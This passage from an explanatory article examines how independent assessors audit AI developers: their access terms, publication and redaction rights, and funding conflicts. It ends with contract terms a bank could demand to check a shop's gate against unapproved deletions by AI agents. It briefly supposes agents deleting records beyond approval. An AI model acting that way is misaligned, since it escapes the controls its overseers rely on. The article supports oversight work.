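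Reviewers with full access may still be unable to inspect everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a company of Anthropic's size. In his experience, two auditors in a large environment find real problems in the areas they have time to reach. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

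### What assessors may publish

Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm the statement, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

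Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will send its complete findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and report publicly what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. If Transluce asked for ten sets of test results and received six, for example, readers could use that to judge how far to trust a favourable conclusion.

METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may demand cuts only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly that it considers a cut excessive. Assessors at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need permission to publish. Readers therefore learn little from an announcement that a company has "independent assessors" unless it also gives the assessors' terms.

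An assessor can also tell readers whether the withheld material matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers agents used inside four AI companies, opens with a statement that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers cannot verify this statement, but it gives them more information than redactions alone would.

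### Who counts as independent

The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, with its AI business, Faculty, leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, and Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

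The letter has a point, because a harsh report could cost Accenture far more than the fee for the assessment. Readers can't rule out that Accenture would soften a finding, though this incentive doesn't show that it would. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for funding evaluators, and says it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

It is also unclear whether Goodfire counts as an outsider. thezvi thinks its work looks much like a contract job for OpenAI, and cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

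METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, but its *Featured Research* says companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it model access and free usage. According to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*, it also refuses donations from those companies' employees and raised $71 million in six months. Critics point out that some of its staff used to work at the companies it assesses, and that some of its main funders are connected to effective altruism, a movement with many supporters in AI safety. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned its links to people and investors around Anthropic.

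An assessor that takes no money from a company can still depend on it for the next invitation. The company may also influence how the findings are written up. When METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final version. Qualified assessors with no ties would be hard to find, because many people who understand these systems learned about them at the companies that build them. Assessors can at least disclose their funding, other business, former employers and any rights the company has over the text.

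All of these arrangements are voluntary. OpenAI says its programme supports its commitments under the White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026, but the companies still control much of what outsiders see. Illinois will require AI developers to undergo audits from 2028. A legal requirement could stop a company from ending inspections after a bad report, but outsiders will learn more only if the auditors examine the right things and can publish what they find.

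### What carries over to ordinary deployers

Assessors at AI developers mostly study how models behave during training and testing. A company that rents a model from one of those developers has no training data to show, and few such companies would host a team of six for four months. But their safeguards are easier to inspect than a model's behavior, because they are mainly permissions, gates and logs. An assessor doesn't need to understand how the model works to check whether a gate blocks an unapproved deletion.

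Some of the lessons about access, scope and publication rights still apply. A bank that wants to check the shop's deletion rule could ask for these terms in its contract:

- The shop gives notice before it changes the wording of the criterion.
- The inspection covers every agent that can delete records, and every route by which it can do so.
- The assessor, not the shop, chooses which deletions to examine and gets the storage service's own records.
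- The assessor may try to break the rule using dummy records.
- The assessor tells the bank what access it asked for and didn't get.
- The shop can remove only information in categories agreed beforehand, such as customers' names.
- The assessor discloses who pays it and what other business it has with the shop.

A bank may have enough bargaining power to get these terms, but the shop's individual customers don't. They would need a report that the shop makes public, and someone with the time to read it. OpenAI's terms drew critics within days, but few outsiders will compare a small company's criteria with an assessor's findings.

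An inspection also goes out of date when the shop changes the model, the tools or the gate. The shop could publish the versions the assessor examined alongside the criterion, so that customers can see when a report no longer describes the system in use.
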